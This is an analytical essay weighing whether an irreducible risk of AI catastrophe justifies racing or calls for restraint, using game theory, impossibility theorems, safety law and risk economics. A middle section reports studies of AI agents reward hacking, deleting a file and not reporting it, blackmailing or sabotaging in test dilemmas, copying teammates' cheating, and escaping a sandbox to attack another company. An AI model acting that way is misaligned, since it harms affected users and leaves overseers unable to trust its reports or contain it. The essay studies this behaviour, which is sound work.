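# Does an Irreducible Risk from AI Justify Racing or Call for Caution?

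## The argument that unavoidable risk makes caution pointless

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or beats people at nearly every mental task. Many researchers fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, either through misuse or by escaping human control. Developers can reduce this risk through safety work, which here means anything that makes a catastrophe less likely but takes money or time or makes the system less capable. Examples include testing a model for months before release and leaving out a dangerous ability. Hardly anyone expects safety work to eliminate the risk entirely, and the risk that remains after all of this work is called the irreducible risk.

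Some people say the remaining risk makes caution pointless, so a developer or a country may as well race, meaning develop as fast as possible without slowing for safety. Others say rivals should act together because none of them can remove the danger alone. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slowdown and politicians in Washington replied that China would take the lead.

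### Two claims in one argument

Written out in full, the case for racing has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI carries some chance of catastrophe.
2. No amount of safety work will bring that chance to zero.
3. Safety work that leaves a catastrophe possible is wasted.
4. If one developer or state slows down, its rivals will keep going.
5. The rivals who keep going are less careful, or have worse aims, than the one that slowed.
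6. So the careful party should race.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the futility claim, that safety work is useless because some risk remains. Premises 4 and 5 make up the claim about rivals, that restraint by one party only hands the lead to somebody worse. Either claim can be false even if the other is true.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs a 20% chance of catastrophe without safety work and a 12% chance with it, and that nothing can lower the risk below 12%. Premise 2 is then true, but premise 3 is false because safety work reduces the risk by eight percentage points. Rivals might overtake the developer while it does this work, so the claim about rivals could still be true.

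Suppose instead that there are no rivals and safety work is useless, so the chance of disaster is 20% however carefully the developer builds the technology. The futility claim is then correct, but it gives no reason to hurry. Without rivals, the developer has time to ask whether to build the technology at all. To justify racing, an advocate also needs the claim about rivals, or a very large benefit from having the technology soon.

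### Who argues for speed

The best-known advocates of speed mostly make the rival claim and leave the futility claim alone.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and that big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". He dismisses the idea that software could decide to murder the human race as something out of the movies. He rejects premise 1, so he does not need premise 3 and does not argue that safety work fails against a danger that persists.

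Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument about rivals in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. As the newsletter post Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* summarises it, whoever first reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could gain decisive military and economic advantages, and poor security at American labs could let China steal the research. But he is far from fatalistic about safety, and his writing implies that he wants more work on it. His blog post, For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, describes the control of AI systems as "very much an unsolved technical problem" and compares the situation to building nuclear weapons with shaky methods of targeting them.

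The Tyler Cowen of that title is an economist at George Mason University. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (April 2023), he wrote that a slowdown would damage American security and that the delay "would accomplish very little". This comes closer to calling caution futile than anything in Andreessen, though Cowen objects to delay and not to safety work in general. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (May 2023), he argued that the old stability is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose. He thought waiting would bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also saw no prospect of international cooperation, given that governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization. Yet in the same essay he supports alignment research and mentions that he has paid for some of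 it, so he does not believe premise 3.

Cowen also argues in the essay, separately from both claims, that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that he assumes without saying so that most unforeseen outcomes turn out well. The objection seems right. Not knowing whether a plane will land safely is a poor reason to board it, and Cowen's only answer to that comparison is that everyone is already on board.

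On 15 March 2026 The Free Press ran Cowen's column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", under a line saying that government feels tempted to put brakes on AI and "our enemies won't". In the closing passage, which Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) reprints, he asks for "some tech accelerationism" but also for some anti-war suspicion of Washington, since the government with the strongest AI may become "the bad guy itself". He is doubting premise 5 here, though he accepts premise 4. By the summer he held premise 4 in its widest form, answering "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

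American officials made the rival claim plainly. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 13 September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). In the same remarks he said that companies wanting to slow down should do so, which is hard to reconcile with the view that caution is worthless. He also rejected an international AI agency but expected Presidents Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent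 wanted the labs to be accountable for what they build and the United States to stay ahead of China.

Qi's article gives the view from the other side. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, tells Qi that the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". So Ma expects American firms to race through a pause they proposed themselves, just as Johnson expects China to race through an American pause.

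### Hirschman and the futility claim

So the futility claim has no famous proponent, and people seem to meet it more in conversation than in print. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected objections she had heard to slowing AI, including "for all your efforts you'll probably just die a few years later". The mood is still recognisable, and it follows a pattern much older than AI.

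The economist Albert Hirschman described the pattern in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), where he sorted two centuries of objections to social reform into three theses. The perversity thesis is that a reform worsens the problem it was supposed to cure. The jeopardy thesis is that it endangers something valuable already won. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing that matters. Hirschman's examples of futility arguments include Tocqueville, who argued that the French Revolution completed much that the monarchy had already begun, and the Italian theorists Mosca and Pareto, who held that a small elite rules whether or not the masses vote. Each treats the changes people do achieve as superficial because something deeper stays the same.

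The futility claim about AI has the same structure. In it, the irreducible risk is the deep fact, and the eight percentage points in the invented example are the surface. Hirschman also found a related thesis among progressives, who liked to say that history was going their way and nobody could stop it. Cowen's "Not much" fits this progressive version.

The claim that caution would let a reckless rival win is an example of what Hirschman called perversity, where an effort to reduce a danger increases it. Hirschman noticed that people often combine perversity with futility, the claim that the effort changes nothing, even though an effort that changes nothing can hardly make matters worse. The conflict is severe here because one reason to fear a reckless rival winning is that reckless developers cause more accidents. If safety work achieves nothing, a careless winner is no more likely to cause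 an accident than a careful one. Someone who holds both claims can still want their own side to win because of its values or power, but not because the rival is reckless.

An argument can fit this familiar pattern and still be right, because some efforts really are futile. But the pattern is a reason to check whether somebody has rounded a modest effect down to zero. Grace describes this habit among people who think about AI risk, such as assuming that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time" or that a regulation is worthless if it misses one dangerous project. She allows that the diagnosis may be unfair, but replies that real effects usually come in finite amounts, which somebody has to measure.

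### The case for acting together

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, also accepts that some risk will remain, but he reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he separates a control problem from a coordination problem. The control problem is that nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than people behave as its makers intend. The coordination problem is political, because every company and government in the world would have to avoid abusing such a system or losing control of it.

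Bengio then observes that perfect coordination would make it unnecessary to solve the control problem, because humanity could decline to run any experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrolled system. The risk is therefore irreducible only for a company acting alone, since another will build the system if it abstains. All the builders together could remove the danger by abstaining, though they would also give up whatever good the system would have done. Bengio explains that they don't abstain because the company collects the profit while everybody shares the risk, as with fossil fuels, so the company gives the risk too little weight.

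Grace disputes premise 4 by pointing out that societies often hold back from valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Biologists organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetically altering babies, even though a country that did might gain an edge and there is no explicit agreement among them to abstain.

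These cases are good evidence against the idea that people build whatever they can, but weaker evidence against Andreessen's and Aschenbrenner's arguments, because few involve a rival who expects the technology to bring military dominance. Grace herself offers only a strong "probably" on whether slowing some AI research is wise, as a first guess to be followed by a good deal of thinking.

Two other replies ask for less than a slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to stop in case stronger evidence shows that stopping is necessary. If opponents grant that humanity might one day need to stop to survive but still refuse to prepare for it, the essay paraphrases their position as "our plan is to die". An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, grants that a US lead over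 China is useful "on the margin", but objects that talk of a race turns this marginal benefit into an absolute duty and exempts AI from the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology goes through.

The two camps are often discussing different policies. Restraint can be unilateral, where one developer or state slows or stops whatever its rivals do, or conditional, where it does so only as long as they do the same. Johnson's warning about a moratorium is an objection to unilateral restraint, while Bengio's call for collective effort is closer to conditional restraint, so a person could agree with both.

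### Two games

Whether conditional restraint can work depends on what each rival wants. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and its main tool for this question is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Everybody driving on the right is an equilibrium, since a lone driver who switches to the left will probably crash. Everybody driving on the left is another.

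Take two developers, A and B, who each either hold back or race. The points below are invented, and A's come first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A gets one more point by racing in either case, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere promise from B does not help, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. For both to hold back, something has to change the payoffs, such as an enforceable penalty for racing.

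Now suppose that if one or both developers race, they risk a shared catastrophe, one that harms every party, whoever caused it. The expected harm is 2 points for each developer in every outcome except joint restraint.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by holding back and −1 by racing, so A races too. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag together but may each run off after a hare. With these numbers, A does better to hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back too.

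In both tables, a developer scores one point lower if it holds back against a rival that is certain to race, so the opposing claim is right about that case. The tables differ when the rival is willing to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would break an agreement if it could get away with it, while in the assurance game, each would keep the agreement as long as it trusted the other to.

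Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the AI companies see themselves in the first table. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he calls their situation "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither company wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". But a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would race even with that assurance, so his description sounds at least as much like the second table.

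Which table fits may depend on how large the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose race can set off a disaster that ends the profits of both. In their model, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. At middling danger, racing and pacing (holding capabilities to the speed at which safety advances) can each be stable, and at high danger racing is no longer stable.

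### What a judge of the argument has to settle

Anyone deciding whether to accept the argument, such as a company's board, an official or a voter, needs answers to eight questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. How much of the risk can nobody remove, for whom, by when and given what choice, and how much would safety work remove?
2. What is it worth to remove part of the risk while the rest stays?
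3. Given the part that stays, should anyone build the system at all, and would waiting help?
4. Does the danger hang over the rivals too, heavily enough that they would sooner hold back together than win?
5. Does a greater danger slow a race down or speed it up?
6. What would one party lose by slowing down alone, and what would it get in return?
7. When states held back or raced in the past, did their rivals behave as premise 4 predicts?
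8. On what terms could rivals slow down together, and how would each of them know that the others were keeping to the terms?

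## Separating the risk that cannot be removed from the risk that can

The developer in the earlier example runs a 20% chance of catastrophe without safety work and a 12% chance with it. The 12 percentage points that remain are the irreducible risk, u, and the 8 points that safety work removes are the reducible risk, x. The size of u depends on who is doing the safety work, how long they have and which choices they are willing to consider. The developer might get u down to 6% with five more years, and it could bring its own share of the danger to zero by cancelling the project. So a claim that some risk is irreducible means little unless it specifies all three conditions.

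### Four things "irreducible" can mean

In its weakest sense, "irreducible risk" means that nobody can prove the system safe. A developer might test a model for a year, find no fault, and still be unable to prove how it will behave in situations the testers never thought of. Some theorists argue that such a proof is impossible even in principle.

People also call a risk irreducible when nobody yet knows how to remove it. Bengio sees the control problem this way, since he thinks a massive collective effort might solve it. Risks like this can fall a long way without reaching zero. In *Airline safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that about one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. An engineer in 1970 could fairly have called the higher rate irreducible only for the aircraft and procedures of the time.

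A risk can also be irreducible for one party because others will build the technology anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each build a system, and each system has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone at both companies. The combined chance of disaster is 19%. If only A abstains, the chance falls to 10% because B's system remains, and the same is true if only B abstains. If both abstain, the risk from these systems is zero, so together the companies can remove the 10% risk that each would still face after abstaining alone.

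Finally, abstaining from advanced AI would not reduce the risk that a pandemic or a nuclear war wrecks civilisation. That risk could be a reason to build AI if it helped to prevent pandemics, but only if it removed more danger than it added. An AI that cut the chance of a ruinous pandemic from 5% to 1% but added a 12% chance of its own disaster would make catastrophe more likely overall.

The case for racing depends on the danger persisting even if the careful party holds back, either because rivals will build anyway or because the danger has nothing to do with AI. But people who say "the risk will never be zero" usually point to the lack of any guarantee of safety, or to how unreliable today's methods are. Neither is evidence about what would happen if a developer held back. If the methods are unreliable now but improving, that is a reason to wait for better ones. An advocate of racing still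 has to provide separate evidence about what rivals will do.

### Impossibility theorems

The best-known defender of the view that nobody could ever guarantee safety is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people cannot reliably predict, understand or check the decisions of a system much smarter than they are, and so cannot control it. His earlier paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that no machine can follow every order, because a machine told to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does. This is true, but it is also true of taxi drivers, who can still take passengers where they ask to go.

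In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) also collected the formal results and sorted the theorems into five groups by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. They offer the theorems as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for researchers and policymakers, but admit that some don't apply widely because they are too specific or make hidden assumptions.

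People in this debate most often cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, such as never giving out instructions for a bomb, no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, some of which are easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies the theorem to human-level AI, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

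*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why no program can read any AI's code and always report correctly whether that AI will behave well. Suppose such a checker existed. An adversary could then write an AI that runs a copy of the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the result is "aligned", and behaves perfectly if the result is "misaligned". The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Real computers have finite memory, so in theory somebody could check one by going through all its possible states. But that would take a much bigger computer, and checking the bigger computer would take one bigger still.

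Rice's theorem is sound, but it is about arbitrary programs, and no developer has to certify every program that anybody could write. Melo and colleagues point out that a developer can start from components with proven good behaviour and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many provably aligned systems. They also describe a second program that checks every output and replaces any that fails with a harmless reply. Somebody has to write that checker, though, which means putting human values into code. The guarantee can also fail if a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent (a system that acts step by step on its own) without capping the number of steps. Melo and colleagues do not come close to giving a method for building safe superintelligence, but they show that Rice's theorem does not rule one out.

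Engineers can prove that some programs meet their specifications. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof of this for seL4, the small core of an operating system. A large AI model is much harder to check, and nobody has a specification of good behaviour to check it against, so in practice developers may well have to go without such a proof for a long time.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* allows that an AI could be safe even if nobody can prove it within a given formal system. The theorem is therefore consistent with both a one-in-a-billion and a nine-in-ten chance of disaster, so it does not give a value for u.

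*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes much further, arguing from an impossibility theorem that whole research programmes are "self-defeating", including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and the use of AI to help with alignment research. This does not follow, even if no method can deliver perfect safety. A method that finds and removes half the dangerous faults in a model still makes the model safer.

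Yampolskiy thinks nobody should build superintelligence, and he does not use his arguments to recommend a race. His position fits his premises better than racing would, because a system that nobody can control is no safer if the United States builds it than if China does.

### Unknown risks and unchangeable risks

Cowen's argument rests on the claim that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, not on mathematics. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander's 2023 reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reduces the reasoning to two steps: the situation is completely uncertain, and "Therefore, it'll be fine."

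Alexander then tries three ways of repairing the argument, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first is that new things have rarely killed humanity, so the starship probably won't either. But this depends on which past cases one counts. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since farming began, while by Alexander's count each of a dozen or so more intelligent successor species wiped out its predecessor. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. By that method, listing more possible outcomes would lower the estimated chance of extinction. The third is that an unproven danger should be treated as having zero probability, which is how some doctors reasoned early in 2020, when no study had yet shown that the new coronavirus spread between people.

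These replies work, but Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which is to assign 50%, is weaker. It has the same problem he found with the hundred outcomes, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. He does not rely on it for AI, where he puts the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about the details.

More important for the argument about racing, not knowing the size of a risk is different from being unable to change it. Suppose a developer cannot say whether its system carries a 2% or a 40% chance of catastrophe, but has good reason to think that six more months of testing would halve the chance. Testing would then lower the risk from 2% to 1%, or from 40% to 20%, even though the developer still would not know which. A roulette player, by contrast, knows the odds exactly but cannot change them.

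Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks people often mistake AI for that sort of game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls people who imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and he calls this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation". In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts that the risk will never be precisely zero but says the right choices can make it "very small".

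Amodei has an interest in believing this, since he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful builder lowers the danger for everyone. He also gives no figure for "very small". But part of his claim, that the danger varies with what developers do, can be tested.

### How much misbehaviour varies with effort

Nobody can measure how often advanced AI causes a catastrophe, because it has not yet caused one. Researchers measure lesser misbehaviour instead.

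In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass whatever check is in place. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

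Cheating rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so cheating is not a fixed property of the technology. But Gray Swan compared finished products that differ in size, age and training, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to safety work. Comparisons within one company are a little more informative. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% against 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The margins of error are wide, though, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal adds that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. The ranking of the models also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

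Measuring what effort achieves requires changing the effort while keeping the model the same. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) did this by changing only the instructions. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the harshest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Even then, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The remaining 8.5% is irreducible for somebody who can only reword the instructions, but a developer can also retrain the model.

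*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers retrained a model to behave better in fictional dilemmas where it is tempted to blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. The older model Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptation in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

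The team got the same improvement from a set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations looked nothing like the tests. The result depended heavily on having an AI rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial reduction from training on documents of this kind.

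These experiments are better evidence than the Gray Swan ranking that safety work causes the difference. They also show that a low score can mislead, because training on scenarios like the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

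Agents that rarely cheat in tests may also cheat more often outside them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents which rarely cheat alone mostly cheat after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Testing agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often they cheat in teams. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to spot cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because testers also miss some cases.

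All these studies measure misbehaviour, not catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues say that models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk. Small failures do have some connection to large ones. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to beat a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But nobody knows how to convert a rate of cheating into a chance of disaster, and cutting cheating by nine-tenths might reduce the chance of disaster by much less.

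Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models and have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale. They warn that techniques that work today may become less effective as models grow more capable, though they have not yet seen this happen. The warning applies most to catastrophe, which would probably involve a system more capable than any they tested. The value of x is plainly large for the misbehaviour that researchers can measure, and it is probably above zero for catastrophe, though nobody knows how large it is in that case.

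### As low as reasonably practicable

Mines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors also carry risks that nobody can remove entirely. British law requires these risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means. Part of an unsupported mine roadway had collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine, but the court considered the roadway that had collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

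The test deliberately favours safety. Suppose a precaution costs £3 million and would prevent £2 million of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the employer would probably have to pay for it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets no single ratio. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers and ten times for high risks to the public. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so a developer under the same rule could not just assert that its remaining 12% risk was irreducible.

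A risk can be too high to accept even after a developer has done everything practicable to reduce it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Executive treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable in almost any circumstances. If the invented 12% chance of catastrophe were a chance of killing everyone, spread evenly over a century, each person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 800 a year. That exceeds both limits, so by this standard the developer should not operate the system, however well it had done its safety work.

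ALARP applies only imperfectly to AI. Engineers can often estimate the risk of a mine or a reactor from records of past accidents, but AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. The rule also depends on one law covering everybody. A mine owner could not excuse missing props by saying that a careless competitor would dig the coal instead, partly because the competitor had to obey the same law. American and Chinese AI developers share no such law, so ALARP can be used to rebut the claim that safety work is wasted, but not the claim about rivals.

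### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to change the meaning of "irreducible" partway through the argument. Someone starts with "nobody can prove it is safe" and ends with "so it makes no difference whether we build it". A listener can expose the switch by asking for whom the risk is irreducible, because the answer turns out to be about China, which was not part of the original evidence.

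Another mistake is to read a theorem as if it gave a probability. A good check is to apply the same argument to a word processor. Rice's theorem covers word processors too, so if the argument implies that they are doomed, it is flawed.

Some people call a risk irreducible when they mean that they would rather not give up what reducing it would require. They can usually name the measure and often what they would lose by taking it, as when a company says that six more months of testing is impossible because a competitor would launch first. That may be a good reason to skip the testing, but it should be counted as a drawback of testing, and the risk that the testing would have removed is still part of x.

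People also treat the current value of u as permanent. They give a number without a date, or cite an old model's failures as if newer models must share them.

Optimists also make a mistake when they equate a low score on a test with a low chance of catastrophe. The warning sign is that the score improves after the developer trains on similar scenarios, but the results of independent audits don't change.

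## Calculating what safety work is worth when some risk remains

If a single decision-maker has no rivals, as with a world government or the only company able to build advanced AI, no rival systems add to u. The futility claim must then be justified without the claim about rivals. Whether it holds depends on how much the decision-maker gains by lowering the reducible risk while u stays the same.

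### The chance of surviving both risks

The developer in the earlier example had a 12% irreducible risk and an 8-point reducible risk, for a total of 20%. Adding them is a shorthand, because both dangers can be present in the same future, which the sum would count twice. The two dangers are independent if neither makes the other more or less likely. From here on, x means the chance that the removable danger would cause a catastrophe if it were the only danger.

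Humanity has to escape both dangers. It escapes the irreducible one with probability 1 − u, and in a fraction 1 − x of those futures it escapes the other one too:

chance of survival = (1 − u)(1 − x)

If safety work lowers x by an amount d, the chance of survival becomes (1 − u)(1 − x + d), so the gain is (1 − u) × d. The reduction helps only if the irreducible danger doesn't strike, because if it does, everyone dies anyway.

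For the developer, x is about 9.1%, since 0.88 × 0.909 is 0.80. Removing all of it gains 0.88 × 9.1, or 8 percentage points, as before. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows the effect of safety work that cuts x from 20% to 10%.

| Irreducible risk (u) | Survival before | Survival after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 30% | 56% | 63% | 7 points |
| 90% | 8% | 9% | 1 point |
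| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The gain from safety work shrinks as u rises, but it reaches zero only when catastrophe is certain. Few people who want to race believe catastrophe is certain, since there would then be little point in winning. A more modest version of premise 3 is that the gain can be too small to justify the cost. This is true of some safety work, but showing it requires comparing the cost and the gain in each case.

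The figures in the table hold only if the two dangers are independent. If they could never occur together, the same safety work would gain the full 10 points at any u up to 80%. If they overlap completely, so that the removable danger occurs only in futures where the irreducible one does too, the work gains nothing, even when u is 30%.

This is a much better argument for futility than the mere fact that some risk remains. An AI system looking for a way out of its developer's control might act like the burglar, so that blocking one route would only send it down another. But the argument applies to blocking routes one at a time, not to training a system that doesn't look for a way out. The retraining experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are mildly encouraging, because training on conversations about ethical dilemmas improved behaviour in tests that looked nothing like those conversations.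 Anyone who uses the burglar argument still has to show that the dangers overlap almost completely.

### The dead-anyway effect and the why-bother effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, consider a person with 50 units of wealth and a 25% chance of dying. Under their assumptions about how much he values life and money, he would pay 15.7 units to reduce that chance to 18.75%. It is therefore rational for him to give up almost a third of his wealth even though three-quarters of the original risk would remain.

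They also found that a person in greater danger will often pay more for the same small reduction in risk, because he will probably not live to use the money. They call this the dead-anyway effect. For example, someone with a fatal disease may sensibly spend nearly all his money on a small chance of a cure.

The effect follows from the standard formula for the value of a statistical life, which is the price people put on small reductions in risk, scaled up to one expected death. Andersson and Treich (2009), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, give the example of a city of 100,000 people where safer roads would cut expected deaths from five a year to two. If each resident would pay $150 a year for this, the city could raise $15 million to prevent three deaths, which makes $5 million per statistical life. For an individual, the formula is:

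value of a statistical life = (value of being alive − value of being dead) ÷ expected value of an extra dollar

The expected value of an extra dollar is the average of its value if the person lives and its value if they die, weighted by the chance of each. A dollar is usually worth less to somebody who dies, since it can only go to heirs. A higher risk of death therefore lowers the denominator of the fraction and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the result goes up. In the simplest version, where the person has no heirs and every dollar is equally useful, the result is their wealth divided by their chance of survival. For someone with $600,000, that is $750,000 at an 80% chance of survival and $7.5 million at 8%.

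That seems to contradict the futility claim, since people in a more dangerous world would spend more on safety. But Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that under reasonable assumptions, other risks of death lower the amount a person will pay to reduce the risk in question. A large background risk can lower that amount substantially, while a small one has little effect. Economists call this the why-bother effect, and it comes from the same 1 − u as in the survival formula.

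A game of Russian roulette with two revolvers shows how the why-bother and dead-anyway effects combine. A man with $600,000 and no heirs must face both guns, each with six chambers. The first holds three bullets that nobody can remove, and the second holds one that he can pay to remove. Without the first gun, removing that bullet would raise his chance of survival from 5/6 to 1. With the first gun, it raises his chance only from 5/12 to 1/2, so the gain is half as large (the why-bother effect). But he is also half as likely to live to spend the money he keeps, so giving up money is half as great a loss (the dead-anyway effect). The two effects cancel out, and he should pay up to $100,000 whether or not the first gun exists.

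If someone's money is worthless to him after death, an independent irreducible risk makes no difference to how much he should spend on reducing other risks. Money would also be worthless after human extinction, because there would be no heirs, but people can enjoy it before a catastrophe. Instead of safety work, society could spend the same resources on hospitals or holidays, which would be worth having even if the world ended ten years later.

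If money has some value in a doomed future, the why-bother effect dominates. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much there as in a future where humanity survives, and x is 20%. An irreducible risk of 1% then lowers the price worth paying for a small cut in x by less than 1%, a risk of 30% lowers it by about a fifth, and a risk of 90% lowers it by five-sixths. A high u is therefore a reason to spend less on safety work. Some expensive measures will stop being worthwhile well before u reaches 100%, but cheap ones will remain worthwhile at much higher values of u.

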